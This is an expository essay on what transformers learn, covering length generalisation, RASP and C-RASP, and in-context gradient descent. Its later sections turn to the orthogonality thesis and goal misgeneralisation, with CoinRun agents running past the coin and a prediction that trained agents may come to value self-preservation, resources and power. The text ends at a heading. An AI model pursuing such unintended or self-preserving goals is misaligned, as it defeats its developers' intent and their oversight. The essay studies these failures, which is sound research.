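On some tasks, training from random weights finds an algorithm a person could have written. The trained network then works on inputs longer than any in its training data, which is called length generalisation. Researchers have tried to work out what separates these tasks from tasks like parity.

### The RASP-L conjecture

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley et al., 2023) begins with a counting task. The prompt gives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and the transformer has to write 2, 3, 4, 5, then stop. After training on sequences of up to 50 numbers, it counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100. A short program solves the task: write the first number, then keep writing the last number plus 1 until you reach the second number. A transformer can run this program with the same weights at every length.

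They conjectured that a transformer that has fully learned its training data will probably generalise to longer inputs under three conditions:

- One setting of the weights can compute the correct next token at every input length.
- A person can write this computation as a short program in RASP-L, a restricted version of RASP.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them but fails on longer inputs.

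RASP-L leaves out operations that a transformer can represent but probably wouldn't learn. RASP allows any elementwise function and any arithmetic on positions. In RASP-L, numbers are small integers, and a program can only compare positions or step to the next or previous one. For example, it can't halve a position to find the middle of the input, because the position vectors that make this work for 20 tokens may not work for 50.

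| Task | Short RASP-L program found? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Almost perfect at twice the training length |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Perfect with at least 10 extra symbols |
| Copy a string without repeated symbols | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sort numbers | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
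| Copy a string made of two symbols | No | Failed |
| Add decimal numbers | No | No better than chance with 5 extra tokens |
| Parity | No | No better than chance with 5 extra tokens |

Even on an easy task like counting, the network didn't generalise at all when all the training sequences had the same length. This may help explain why most of the sorting networks that Gatmiry and colleagues trained failed on longer lists. Their training data contained only lists of 16 numbers, whereas Zhou and colleagues trained on every length up to a maximum.

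Many explanations could fit four successes and three failures, so Zhou and colleagues also changed the hard tasks so that short programs could solve them. For addition, they put a marker before each digit, which let the network find matching digits without arithmetic on positions. They also reversed the answer so that the network could work out each carry as the hand-coded adders do. Most networks trained on numbers of more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers, even when a carry passed through every column.

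Addition still has a RASP-L program when the answer is written in the usual order, but the program is much longer. Networks trained on random sums failed on long carries but succeeded once the researchers made long carries common in the training data. Zarechnev's tiny adder also needed extra examples with carries.

For parity, the researchers had the network write out intermediate steps, called a scratchpad or chain of thought. The network listed the marker of each 1 in the string, followed by the parity so far. Most networks trained on more than 35 bits could then handle 50. But a scratchpad can also make a task harder. For finding the most frequent symbol, the researchers designed one that seems natural to people but has no short RASP-L program, and it lowered accuracy.

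The conjecture is about what trained networks do, and doesn't claim that their weights resemble compiled ones. A practical weakness is that failing to think of a short program doesn't prove that none exists. RASP-L also had no complete formal definition, which made it hard to prove that a task was outside it.

### A formal version

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, used C-RASP, an exactly defined programming language. A C-RASP program can count the positions so far that meet some condition, add and subtract counts, and test whether one count is no larger than another. In their version, a program can also look back a fixed distance and use repeating position patterns, such as whether a position is odd or even.

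Majority has a three-line program:

```
ones(i)   = number of positions j ≤ i that contain a 1
zeros(i)  = number of positions j ≤ i that contain a 0
answer(i) = not (ones(i) ≤ zeros(i))
```

The program's output is its answer at the last position. For 10110, the counts are 3 ones and 2 zeros, so the program correctly finds a majority of ones.

Huang and colleagues proved that no C-RASP program computes parity for strings of every length. A program can compare the number of ones with a fixed list of odd numbers, but a long enough string can have more ones than the largest number on the list. The counting program that Shaw and colleagues wrote fails for this reason. A C-RASP program can check whether a string of a's has an even length, though, by checking whether its last position is even. Patterns in the positions don't help with parity because the ones can be anywhere in the string.

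C-RASP programs also can't copy arbitrary strings. If we cut a program's input in half, all the information it needs from the first half to process the second fits into a summary whose length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Copying 1,000 random bits requires all 1,000 of them, but the base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is only about 10.

The main theorem is about an idealised learner. For each n, the learner selects a transformer that can read n tokens and matches the target function on every input of up to n/2 tokens, with nearly the lowest complexity among all such transformers. Complexity includes the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision, the size of the weights and the attention that depends on position alone. If a C-RASP program computes the target, then for all large enough n the selected transformer is correct on every input of up to n tokens.

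The proof works by elimination. If complexity stays below a fixed limit, the transformers can implement only finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes a mistake at some input length, and the learner discards it once the training inputs reach that length. Eventually only correct algorithms are left.

Gradient descent doesn't search for the least complex transformer, and real training uses only a sample of the possible inputs. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes that a later extension of C-RASP also depends on an idealised learner. The theorem also doesn't give a sufficient training length, and according to *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026), no general method can compute one for every C-RASP program.

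Ordinary training nevertheless followed the theory closely. Huang and colleagues trained transformers on 17 simple formal languages with strings of up to 50 symbols, and tested them on strings of 101 to 150. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The transformers generalised to the longer strings on the 13 and failed on the four. One of those four looks easy, because the network only has to tell whether the last symbol other than "e" is a "b".

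For each task, the researchers tried different settings until one worked well on strings of up to about 100 symbols. Their successes therefore show only that some setting generalises, and a typical one might not. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026) reports the same division across different random starts, with training strings of up to 200 symbols and test strings of up to 500.

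### Turning trained networks back into programs

A network could generalise to longer inputs without running anything like the program a person would write. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) translates trained transformers back into code, the reverse of what Tracr does, to find out what they compute.

The method first rewrites the whole network as a program in a version of RASP, with a variable for each route information can take through the layers. The program is exactly equivalent to the network if a fixed linear map can replace each layer normalisation. It is also far too long to read. For a transformer with four layers and four heads per layer, it had 16,201,616 lines.

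The method then removes the parts that have little effect on the output. Where possible, it also replaces learned matrices with simple operations, such as attending to the previous position. For the network above, which finds the most frequent symbol, the result was a three-line program. It attends equally to all tokens, which gives the share of each symbol, and outputs the symbol with the largest share.

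The researchers counted an extraction as successful if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program matched the network's prediction at every position the network was trained to predict. They trained small transformers on inputs of up to 50 tokens, tested them on inputs of 51 to 150, and tried several network sizes for each task.

| Tasks | Generalised to longer inputs? | Number of tasks | Programs extracted |
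|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic, such as sorting and copying | Yes | 8 | 8 |
| Algorithmic | No | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages, such as balanced brackets | Yes | 14 | 9 |
| Formal languages | No | 3 | 0 |

People had already written some of the extracted programs. To copy a string without repeated symbols, the network first labels each position with the symbol before it. It then finds the position whose label is the current symbol and copies the symbol at that position. Zhou and colleagues had proposed the same method. For brackets nested at most four deep, the program compares the numbers of opening and closing brackets. It allows a closing bracket if more brackets have opened than closed, another opening bracket if the difference is less than four, and the end of the string if the numbers are equal.

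These successes are good evidence that gradient descent can find short programs, although the program and the network can still differ on one input in ten when they match on 90%. The failures are harder to interpret because the method can fail on a network that does run a short program. This can happen if no linear map can replace the network's layer normalisation, which was a problem for brackets nested at most three deep. The researchers also measured the match on inputs of up to 150 tokens, so a network that ran a short program on inputs of up to 50 tokens but behaved erratically on longer ones could fail the test.

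### Learned weights that match a construction

In at least one case, the trained weights match weights that people had worked out by hand. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues gave a transformer a list of examples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N) and a new input x, and asked for the matching y. Each list followed its own random linear rule, y = w·x, so the network had to infer the rule from the examples.

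One way to do this is to fit a linear model to the examples by gradient descent. If the model's weights start at zero and take one step of size η on the average squared error (with the usual factor of ½), its prediction for x is

(η/N) · [y₁(x₁·x) + … + y_N(x_N·x)].

An attention head without softmax, called linear attention, computes a sum of the same form because it weights each value by the dot product of its key and the query. If the keys are the xᵢ, the values are the yᵢ and the query is x, the head performs one step of gradient descent. For the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) and the new input 3, the formula gives η/2 · (2·3 + 4·6) = 15η. A step size of 0.4 gives 6, which is correct because the rule is y = 2x. The head has to use the same η for every list, so in general one step gives only an approximate answer.

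The researchers wrote down weights for this head and separately trained the same layer from small random weights. Multiplying one pair of the layer's matrices by a number and dividing the other pair by it doesn't change the output. After the researchers corrected for this rescaling, the trained weights matched the constructed ones. A network with the average of the two sets of weights also had the same loss. Both layers got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training.

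Trained networks with more layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, but their predictions closely matched those of a variant that also transforms the inputs at every step. For a five-layer network, averaging the trained and constructed weights increased the loss, so the weights weren't interchangeable even though the predictions were similar. Networks with softmax and layer normalisation matched the construction less closely.

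*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) showed that such a match can depend on the data. (A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that itself runs an optimisation procedure.) In the paper's task, each sequence has its own matrix W. Each vector in the sequence is the previous one multiplied by W, and a single layer of linear attention has to predict the next vector.

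Training provably reaches a hand-written construction that performs one step of gradient descent if the coordinates of the first vector are independent random numbers with the same distribution and a mean of zero. If the first vector is always (1, 1, …, 1), training ends at different weights, which don't perform plain gradient descent. The positive result also assumes that the initial weights already have the construction's pattern of zeros, so training only has to adjust the scale. In simulations, training from ordinary random weights led to a similar pattern.

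Training sometimes reached the construction without solving the task. If the first vector's coordinates are normally distributed with variance σ², training sets the scale of the prediction to 1/(5σ²). On long sequences, the predicted coordinate is the true one multiplied by this scale and by the square of the matching coordinate of the first vector. That square averages σ², so the prediction is on average a fifth of the correct value. Training found the best scale for this construction, but the construction carries out one step of gradient descent, which is too simple an algorithm for the data.

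Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models*, proved that a one-layer transformer trained by gradient descent can learn a wider class of target functions, called teachers. For each output, a teacher averages K chosen input vectors, multiplies the average by a matrix, and may then apply ReLU or a similar function. The class includes a simple image-processing layer and a layer that averages over neighbouring nodes in a graph. The trained transformer recovers both the choice of vectors and the matrix, and its excess loss after T steps falls in proportion to 1/T.

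The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, gradients averaged over all possible data, and attention that depends only on positions. The teachers are also easy targets for gradient descent, because each relevant input is individually correlated with the output, unlike the bits in a hidden parity.

### The globality barrier

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, turned this difference into a measure that applies to many tasks. The globality of a task is the smallest number of input tokens that give useful information about the answer when combined with how often each token occurs in the whole input. For the parity of k hidden bits out of n, with k at most n/2, the globality is k, because any k − 1 bits give no information about the answer. The researchers conjectured that a transformer starting from random weights can efficiently learn to do better than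 chance only if the globality stays constant as inputs get longer.

They tested this on a graph problem that networks can't solve by counting the links at each node, the shortcut Ye and colleagues found. The graph is either a single loop of 2n nodes or two separate loops of n nodes, and the network has to tell whether two given nodes are connected. Every node has the same number of links in both cases. Any n − 1 links look the same in both, so the globality is at least n. Training time grew roughly exponentially with n for networks with 10, 25 and 85 million parameters. The smallest network failed at n = 7 and above, even after 100,000 training steps with 512 new examples per step.

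The conjecture remains unproved in general. Abbe and colleagues proved that training fails on a variant with either one loop or three, under technical conditions that include limited numerical precision or noise in the gradients. The barrier is in training, since a transformer whose number of layers grows with the logarithm of n can represent the answer.

Globality doesn't explain every failure. For the parity of all the bits, the number of ones in the input already determines the answer, so the globality is low. Hahn and Rofin's argument about sensitivity better explains why transformers struggle with that task.

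### Training on intermediate steps

A scratchpad can split a task with high globality into steps with low globality. For the parity of k known bits, a network can write the running parity after each bit, so each step depends on only two tokens, the previous result and the next bit. For the loop problem, the network can start at one of the two given nodes, follow the links, and list the nodes it passes. Abbe and colleagues found that transformers learned both tasks easily when the training data included these steps.

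The researchers proved that, under the same conditions as before, a transformer with a scratchpad for writing steps still fails on the variant of the loop problem if training doesn't show it what to write.

Long multiplication shows how intermediate steps can help. In the product of two four-digit numbers, the fourth digit from the right depends on all eight input digits. Its column contains four products of digits, and the carry from the columns to its right depends on six more products. If a network writes a running total after each product, each new total depends only on the previous total and the two digits just multiplied.

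In *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, Kim and Suzuki showed how intermediate steps help gradient descent find the bits that determine a parity. They paired the relevant bits, then paired the results, and so on, so that 32 bits need 31 parities, the last of which is the answer. With bits written as ±1, the parity of a pair is the product of its two bits, so multiplying a step's correct value by those two bits gives 1 in every example. With any other pair, the product averages close to zero. The correct pair therefore stands out at every step, whereas the final answer is correlated only with the product of all 32 bits.

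Kim and Suzuki proved that a one-layer transformer can learn all the steps in a single gradient update. During training, the transformer receives the correct earlier steps as input (teacher forcing). They set the feed-forward part by hand to turn the average of two bits into their parity, so the network only has to learn where to attend.

They also trained networks on 64-bit strings in which 32 bits mattered:

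| Training method | Did the network learn parity? |
|---|---|
| Final answers only | No |
| Correct steps as targets, the network's own steps as input | No |
| Correct steps as targets and as input | Yes |
| Correct steps as targets, with later steps switched off until earlier ones work | Yes |

The second method failed because early mistakes spoiled the later steps. For all three methods that use steps, someone has to know which bits matter to write the correct steps, and the final answers don't directly provide that information. The experiment therefore shows that steps make a known algorithm much easier to learn, but not that a network would discover useful steps by itself.

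By late 2026, language models that write out their reasoning were solving open problems in research mathematics, so the failures of small networks that have to answer immediately don't show the limits of what trained transformers can do. Large models are also trained on enormous amounts of text, much of it with worked steps, whereas the networks in these experiments start from random weights and are trained on only one task.

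A network that learns to write out steps may still fail when a problem needs more steps than it saw in training. Abbe and colleagues trained a transformer on loop problems in which following the links took 10 steps, and it failed on problems with the same number of nodes that took 20. When they restricted attention so that each new step could depend only on the question and the latest step, the network generalised to the longer problems. The same method let networks generalise from 30 bits to 50 or 55 on parity, and from 10 digits to 20 on addition.

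The task also affects how far a network can generalise beyond the problem lengths it was trained on. In *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*, Huang, Wen and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer that starts with a value and applies a series of actions to it, writing the new value each time. If exactly one action leads from any value to any other, as with rotations of a wheel, a network trained on short problems provably generalises to much longer ones. If the actions are all the ways of rearranging a set of objects, the network generalises only to problems longer by a constant factor.

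In the second case, the network can learn to solve longer problems by training on its own solutions. The researchers supplied correct steps only for problems with 5 actions. After training the network on these, they had it solve problems with 10 actions and trained it on its solutions. They repeated this with 20 and 40, and each round increased the length of the problems it could solve. They also proved that enough rounds can extend this length to the maximum their set-up allows.

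## What does representability show about the goals a trained AI could have?

An AI system that pursues a goal computes a function from what it observes to what it does, so the difference between representing a function and learning it applies to goals too. People debating the goals of advanced AI sometimes infer what training would produce from what is possible.

### Four claims about an AI's goals

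*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) proposes that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, a claim it calls the orthogonality thesis. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. On this view, an extremely intelligent AI could have making paperclips as its only final goal. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that might not have enough memory for a complicated goal.

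For any particular combination of goal and intelligence, there are four claims that people could make:

- **Possible:** an agent with this combination could exist.
- **Buildable:** someone could make one by some method.
- **Trainable:** a stated training procedure could produce one, with more than a negligible probability.
- **Likely:** that procedure would probably produce one.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost every combination of intelligence level and final goal is possible. He adds in a footnote that giving a superintelligent AI an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans, might still be hard in practice. Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, also takes the thesis to mean that at least one agent with a given combination exists among all possible designs, which doesn't cover every architecture or every way of building an agent. Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*,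 defends a version limited to goals that aren't too complex and don't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

A proof that a network can compute some function needs a further premise at every step towards "likely":

| Conclusion | Further premise needed |
|---|---|
| Possible | The function really is the behaviour of an agent with this goal and this level of intelligence |
| Buildable | Someone can find the weights, or has a method that produces them |
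| Trainable | The data and the objective allow this goal, and training can reach it from ordinary starting weights |
| Likely | Training reaches this goal more often than all the other outcomes together |

For small agents, a proof that the agent is possible can include explicit weights, which are enough to build it. Nobody can write down the weights of a superintelligent agent, but the general theorems about transformers imply that if a program with limited time and memory could behave like one, some transformer could run that program. The theorems don't show that such a program exists.

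### A planner in a five-cell corridor

A corridor with five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right, is simple enough for us to write the weights of an agent by hand. The agent moves one cell left or right at each step. Let r(s) be 1 if cell s is the goal and 0 otherwise. The value V(s) of a cell measures how soon the agent can reach the goal from there:

V(s) = max over moves of [r(s′) + 0.9 V(s′)],

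where s′ is the cell that the move leads to. The factor 0.9 makes later rewards count for less. The goal cell itself has a value of 0, because the game ends there.

We find the values by value iteration, which starts with zero everywhere and applies the formula repeatedly. If the goal is cell 5, the first pass gives V(4) = 1, the second gives V(3) = 0.9, the third V(2) = 0.81 and the fourth V(1) = 0.729. The agent then makes whichever move has the larger value in the brackets, which is always to the right.

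Network layers can carry out each pass. For every cell, one layer computes r(s′) + 0.9 V(s′) for the neighbour on each side, using the same weights everywhere. The next layers pick the larger result using the identity max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). Subtracting 10r(s) and applying ReLU again sets the goal cell's value to 0 and leaves the others unchanged. Four copies of this block are enough to plan for the whole corridor.

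Changing the goal only requires editing r. If we move the 1 from cell 5 to cell 1, the agent goes left, and all the planning weights stay the same. In this tiny world, no cell is harder to pursue than any other. Yudkowsky describes a stronger form of the thesis that fits this example, in which pursuing a goal requires no more complexity than working out how to achieve it.

But this planner can only have goals about which cell to reach. Other designs also limit which goals an agent can have. Yudkowsky's example is AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that can pursue a high reward signal but couldn't easily be given the goal of creating diamonds.

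### A network that learned its own reward map

In *Value Iteration Networks* (2016), Tamar, Wu and colleagues built this kind of planning into a network and trained the rest. The network receives a map of a grid with obstacles and a target, and must choose the next move. Its layers perform value iteration, but it learns the rewards and the effects of each move from examples of shortest paths.

After training, the reward map was very positive at the target, very negative at obstacles and slightly negative everywhere else. Nobody had supplied these rewards; the network had learned them as an objective that its layers used for planning.

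On new maps of 28 by 28 cells, the planning network reached the target 97% of the time, compared with 74.2% and 76.6% for two convolutional networks without a built-in planner. The second convolutional network got slightly more individual moves right than the planning network, but it reached the target less often because a single bad move can make a whole route fail.

An ordinary convolutional network with enough layers could represent the same planning computation. To test whether training would find it as easily, Tamar and colleagues gave each planning layer its own weights instead of one shared set. On 16 by 16 maps, the success rate fell from 99.3% to 95.6%, and with a fifth of the training data it fell from 98.2% to 91.9%. The experiment shows that training can learn the goal for a planner that people designed, but not that training usually produces a planner.

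### Two goals that fit the same training data

Suppose that the corridor contains a coin, and that the coin is in cell 5 in every training example. One planner has the goal of reaching the coin, and another has the goal of reaching the last cell. In training, they compute the same values, make the same moves and have the same loss. They differ only if the coin is somewhere else:

| Coin's position and planner's goal | V(1) | V(2) | V(3) | V(4) | V(5) |
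|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in cell 5, either goal | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Coin in cell 2, goal is the coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Coin in cell 2, goal is the last cell | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

When the coin is in cell 2, an agent that starts in cell 3 goes left if its goal is the coin and right if its goal is the last cell. The training data fit both goals, as they fit both parity programs, so something else has to determine which goal the network learns.

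In a simple case, we can calculate what that is. Let the network compute its rewards as

r(s) = a · coin(s) + b · last(s),

where coin(s) is 1 if cell s contains the coin and last(s) is 1 if it is the last cell. We train only a and b, and the targets are the correct values in the first row of the table. In every training example coin(s) and last(s) are equal, so only the sum a + b affects the output. The loss is zero when a + b = 1.

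The gradients for a and b are also equal, so gradient descent changes both by the same amount and never changes a − b. If training starts at a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, it ends at a = 0.4 and b = 0.6. With the coin in cell 2, moving left from cell 3 is then worth 0.4 and moving right is worth 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so the agent moves right, away from the coin. If a starts at 0.3 and b at 0.1, the agent goes left and takes the coin, so the random starting weights alone determine which goal it pursues.

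A network could also fit the training data with the rule "always move right", without computing any rewards or values. Saying that its goal is to reach the end of the corridor would only describe its behaviour, whereas the planner represents its goal inside the network and uses it to choose moves. To tell the two apart, we could lengthen the corridor and start the agent in cell 6. A planner whose goal is cell 5 would move left, while a network following the rule would keep moving right.

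### Goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran a similar experiment for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left of each level and has to avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained the agent with reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make rewarded behaviour more common. The agent got a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

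The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. The same thing happened when they repeated the training with different random seeds. They called this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent's abilities carried over to the new levels but its behaviour fitted a different goal from the intended one. So in this set-up, the unintended goal was a likely result of training as well as a possible one.

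Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much less common. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) reproduced the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere.

*CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple policy that only moves right, sometimes jumping, got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and holes rather than seeking the coin. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

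Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, which makes the two sets of scores hard to compare. Their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than it would have with an invisible coin, so the coin may have slightly affected its behaviour.

They also tested whether an agent would follow colour or shape. They trained it to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line was in the way. Colour and shape fitted the training data equally well, so the preference for colour came from the inductive bias of the network and the training method.

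### Does the CoinRun agent represent a goal?

The CoinRun agent was trained with two outputs. The actor chooses the moves, and the critic estimates how much reward will follow. Training uses the critic's estimates to improve the actor. If the agent represented a single goal, one might expect the actor and critic to agree.

The actor and critic behaved as if they had different goals, and neither matched the intended goal of reaching the coin. Over 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor went through it in all 114 cases where the agent got that far. The actor behaved as if the goal was to move right, and the critic as if it was to be at the wall.

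This is the same kind of test as lengthening the corridor, and the result looks more like the rule "always move right" than like a planner with a fixed destination. But a planner that valued distance to the right would behave the same way, so the test doesn't settle what the actor computes. Langosco and colleagues state that their experiments don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

Their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation is also about behaviour. It compares the explanation that an agent is pursuing some reward with the explanation that it is following a fixed policy with no goal. If the first explanation makes the agent's path more probable and the agent gets little of the intended reward, its goal has misgeneralised. In a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent heading for the goal's old location was pursuing a goal. For an agent that had memorised a route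 and got stuck, the probability was 0.07. The definition needs a list of candidate goals, which is hard to write for complicated environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that it also doesn't specify how low the reward has to be.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues looked for goals both in behaviour and inside the network (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026). They gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B a map of a grid and asked it to reach a marked square, one move at a time. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it always succeeded. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. From behaviour alone, one might conclude that it had a weak goal of collecting keys, or that the key confused it.

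The researchers then trained small networks, called probes, to read information from the model's activations. The probes recovered a rough map of where the agent and the target were, and plans for several moves ahead. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. This is better evidence of a represented goal than behaviour alone, although a probe can find information that the model doesn't use. The goal was also set from outside, through the prompt, much as we could edit r in the corridor, so we learn little from the experiment about which goals training put into the weights.

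### Training an agent to have the intended goal

If we know which goals training might fail to distinguish, we can train on situations that separate them. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies how many such situations an agent needs.

In the corridor, suppose a share α of the training examples have the coin in cell 2 and the agent always starts in cell 3. An agent that always heads for the last cell misses the coin in those examples and does perfectly in the rest, so its average reward is α below the best possible. If α is 1%, the average reward is 0.99 out of 1, and training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average could return this agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved a general version of this result. It shows that the objective allows the wrong goal, but not that training will produce an agent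 with that goal.

They also studied a different objective, minimax expected regret, which is to make the worst-case regret as small as possible. Regret is the difference between the reward an agent gets in a level and the most that any agent could get there. In the corridor, the agent that heads for the last cell has a regret of 1 when the coin is in cell 2, however rare such levels are. An agent whose worst-case regret is within 0.01 of the lowest possible therefore can't ignore the coin, and the researchers proved that it will do well on any mixture of levels.

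They tested this in three maze games. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. Standard training produced agents that went to the corner unless about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. With methods that search for high-regret levels and train on them more often, 1% was enough. In another game, where the cheese was usually on a dish, 1% was enough for standard training too.

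The methods did not always find the solution the theorem describes. In a game with keys and chests, one of them did worse than standard training because it misjudged how much reward was available. The main versions of the methods also couldn't help if no training level separated the two goals, because the search had no such level to find. The theorem assumes that researchers can train on levels that separate the goals and can reward the right behaviour in them.

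Armstrong and colleagues supplied the missing information in another way. Their method, ACE, compared images from the training levels with unlabelled images from 50 new levels and proposed two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end. A person picked the coin. After further training on the new levels with this goal, the agent got the coin 71.70% of the time. An agent trained to pursue both goals equally, without a person choosing between them, got it 65.42% of the time. They call the problem solved, which is too strong because the agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins. ACE is also proprietary, so others can't easily check how it arrived at the two goals.

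These experiments show that training can produce an intended goal in small games. The CoinRun failure shows that training may be unlikely to produce the same goal when the data don't distinguish it from an easier one. In both cases the network could represent the intended goal, since agents with the same kinds of architecture learned it from better data.

### From possible goals to likely ones

Representability proofs apply equally to good and bad goals. The same proof shows that a network can run a planner whether its reward map is one most people would approve of or one they would find horrifying. Yudkowsky notes that the space of possible designs contains kind AIs as well as paperclip makers. The existence of a network with particular goals, good or bad, is therefore no evidence that training will produce one.

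Defenders of the orthogonality thesis can correctly reply that it is only a claim about what is possible. That claim is still useful. Some people have argued that any sufficiently intelligent AI would work out what is right and do it. A single possible counterexample is enough to refute that argument, even if nobody would ever train that AI. The same reasoning refutes the claim that every intelligent AI must end up caring only about its own survival.

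Geraschenko (2016), in *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal*, worries that people defend a true but useless form of the orthogonality thesis, then rely on a useful but implausible one. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* similarly complains that people blur the claim that unfriendly AI is possible with the claims that it has a substantial chance or is almost certain. The post also polled readers about what the thesis implies. In one poll, 14 of 16 chose the answer that intelligence and goals have almost no relationship, but in a differently worded one, 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility. The samples are tiny and the wording clearly mattered, but some confusion seems likely.

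Several objections to the thesis are about which combinations of intelligence and goals are likely, rather than which are possible. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls a complete separation of intelligence and values unrealistic, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that strange combinations are logically possible, but argues that competition favours agents whose goals lead them to become more intelligent and keep their options open. Even if both papers are right, a paperclip maximiser could still exist, but some goals would be more probable than others in AIs that evolve or compete.

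To work out which possible goals are likely, we need to know how a particular method produces both intelligence and goals. In *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, Ngo asks whether a method lets us vary one without much affecting the other, a property that Ben Garfinkel had called process orthogonality. The corridor planner has this property, and so does a simple game-playing program that searches through possible moves. If we reverse the scores that program gives to outcomes, it becomes as good at losing as it was at winning.

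Ordinary training separates a network's abilities from its goals much less, because the same data and objective shape both. An agent trained only on a very simple task won't develop complex skills, so ordinary training can't combine some goals with high intelligence. Language models may be closer to the game-playing program if they get most of their abilities from predicting text and most of their goals from later training. Ngo regards this as an open empirical question.

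A close link between abilities and goals wouldn't necessarily make AI safer. Ngo predicts that agents trained on hard enough tasks in rich environments will come to value self-preservation, resources and power for their own sake, because agents with these goals do better in training. But *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests that AI with goals compatible with human ones might be about as easy to develop as any other, in which case most developers would choose to build it. Both are claims about what training and developers will probably produce, so neither follows from a proof of what a network can represent.

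## Does counting networks predict what training will find?

One setting of the weights is enough to prove that a network can have a certain goal. To argue that training is likely to produce that goal, people often count the networks that fit the training data. They reason that if most of these networks are of one kind, training will probably produce that kind. Whether this works depends on what they count and on whether gradient descent tends to find the most common kind.

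### The volume of a function

Training starts from random weights, so one natural measure is the probability P(f) that those weights already compute a function f. If the weights are drawn uniformly from a region of parameter space, P(f) is the share of the region's volume in which f_θ = f.

We can calculate these probabilities exactly for a tiny network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output unit. Inputs are −1 or +1, and every unit outputs +1 if its weighted sum is positive and −1 otherwise. We draw all nine parameters independently and uniformly between −1 and 1.

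In a single unit, the bias is larger in size than the two weights together with probability 1/6, and the unit then ignores its inputs. Each of the two weights outweighs the other two numbers just as often, and the unit then copies or negates one input. In the remaining half of cases, the unit computes AND, OR or something similar. It never computes XOR. Combining three such units gives these probabilities:

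| Function of two bits | Number of such functions | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 20.0% |
| Copies or negates one input | 4 | 5.3% |
| AND, OR and similar | 8 | 4.8% |
| XOR and its opposite | 2 | 0.4% |

The network can represent all 16 functions, but a constant function is about 51 times as probable as XOR.

Suppose the training data are the first three rows of the XOR table, which leave out the input where both bits are 1. Only OR and XOR fit these rows. If we pick one of these two functions at random, each has a 50% chance. If we instead draw random weights until the network fits the rows, it computes OR 92.4% of the time and XOR 7.6%. This preference for OR helps if the true function is OR and hurts if it is XOR.

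Volume is closely related to description length. If random weights compute the target function with probability P(f), guessing takes about 1/P(f) attempts to find it. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) explains that the number of training examples needed then grows in proportion to log(1/P(f)). So log₂(1/P(f)) acts like a length in bits. In the tiny network, this length is 2.3 bits for a constant function and 8 bits for XOR.

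### Does gradient descent follow the volume?

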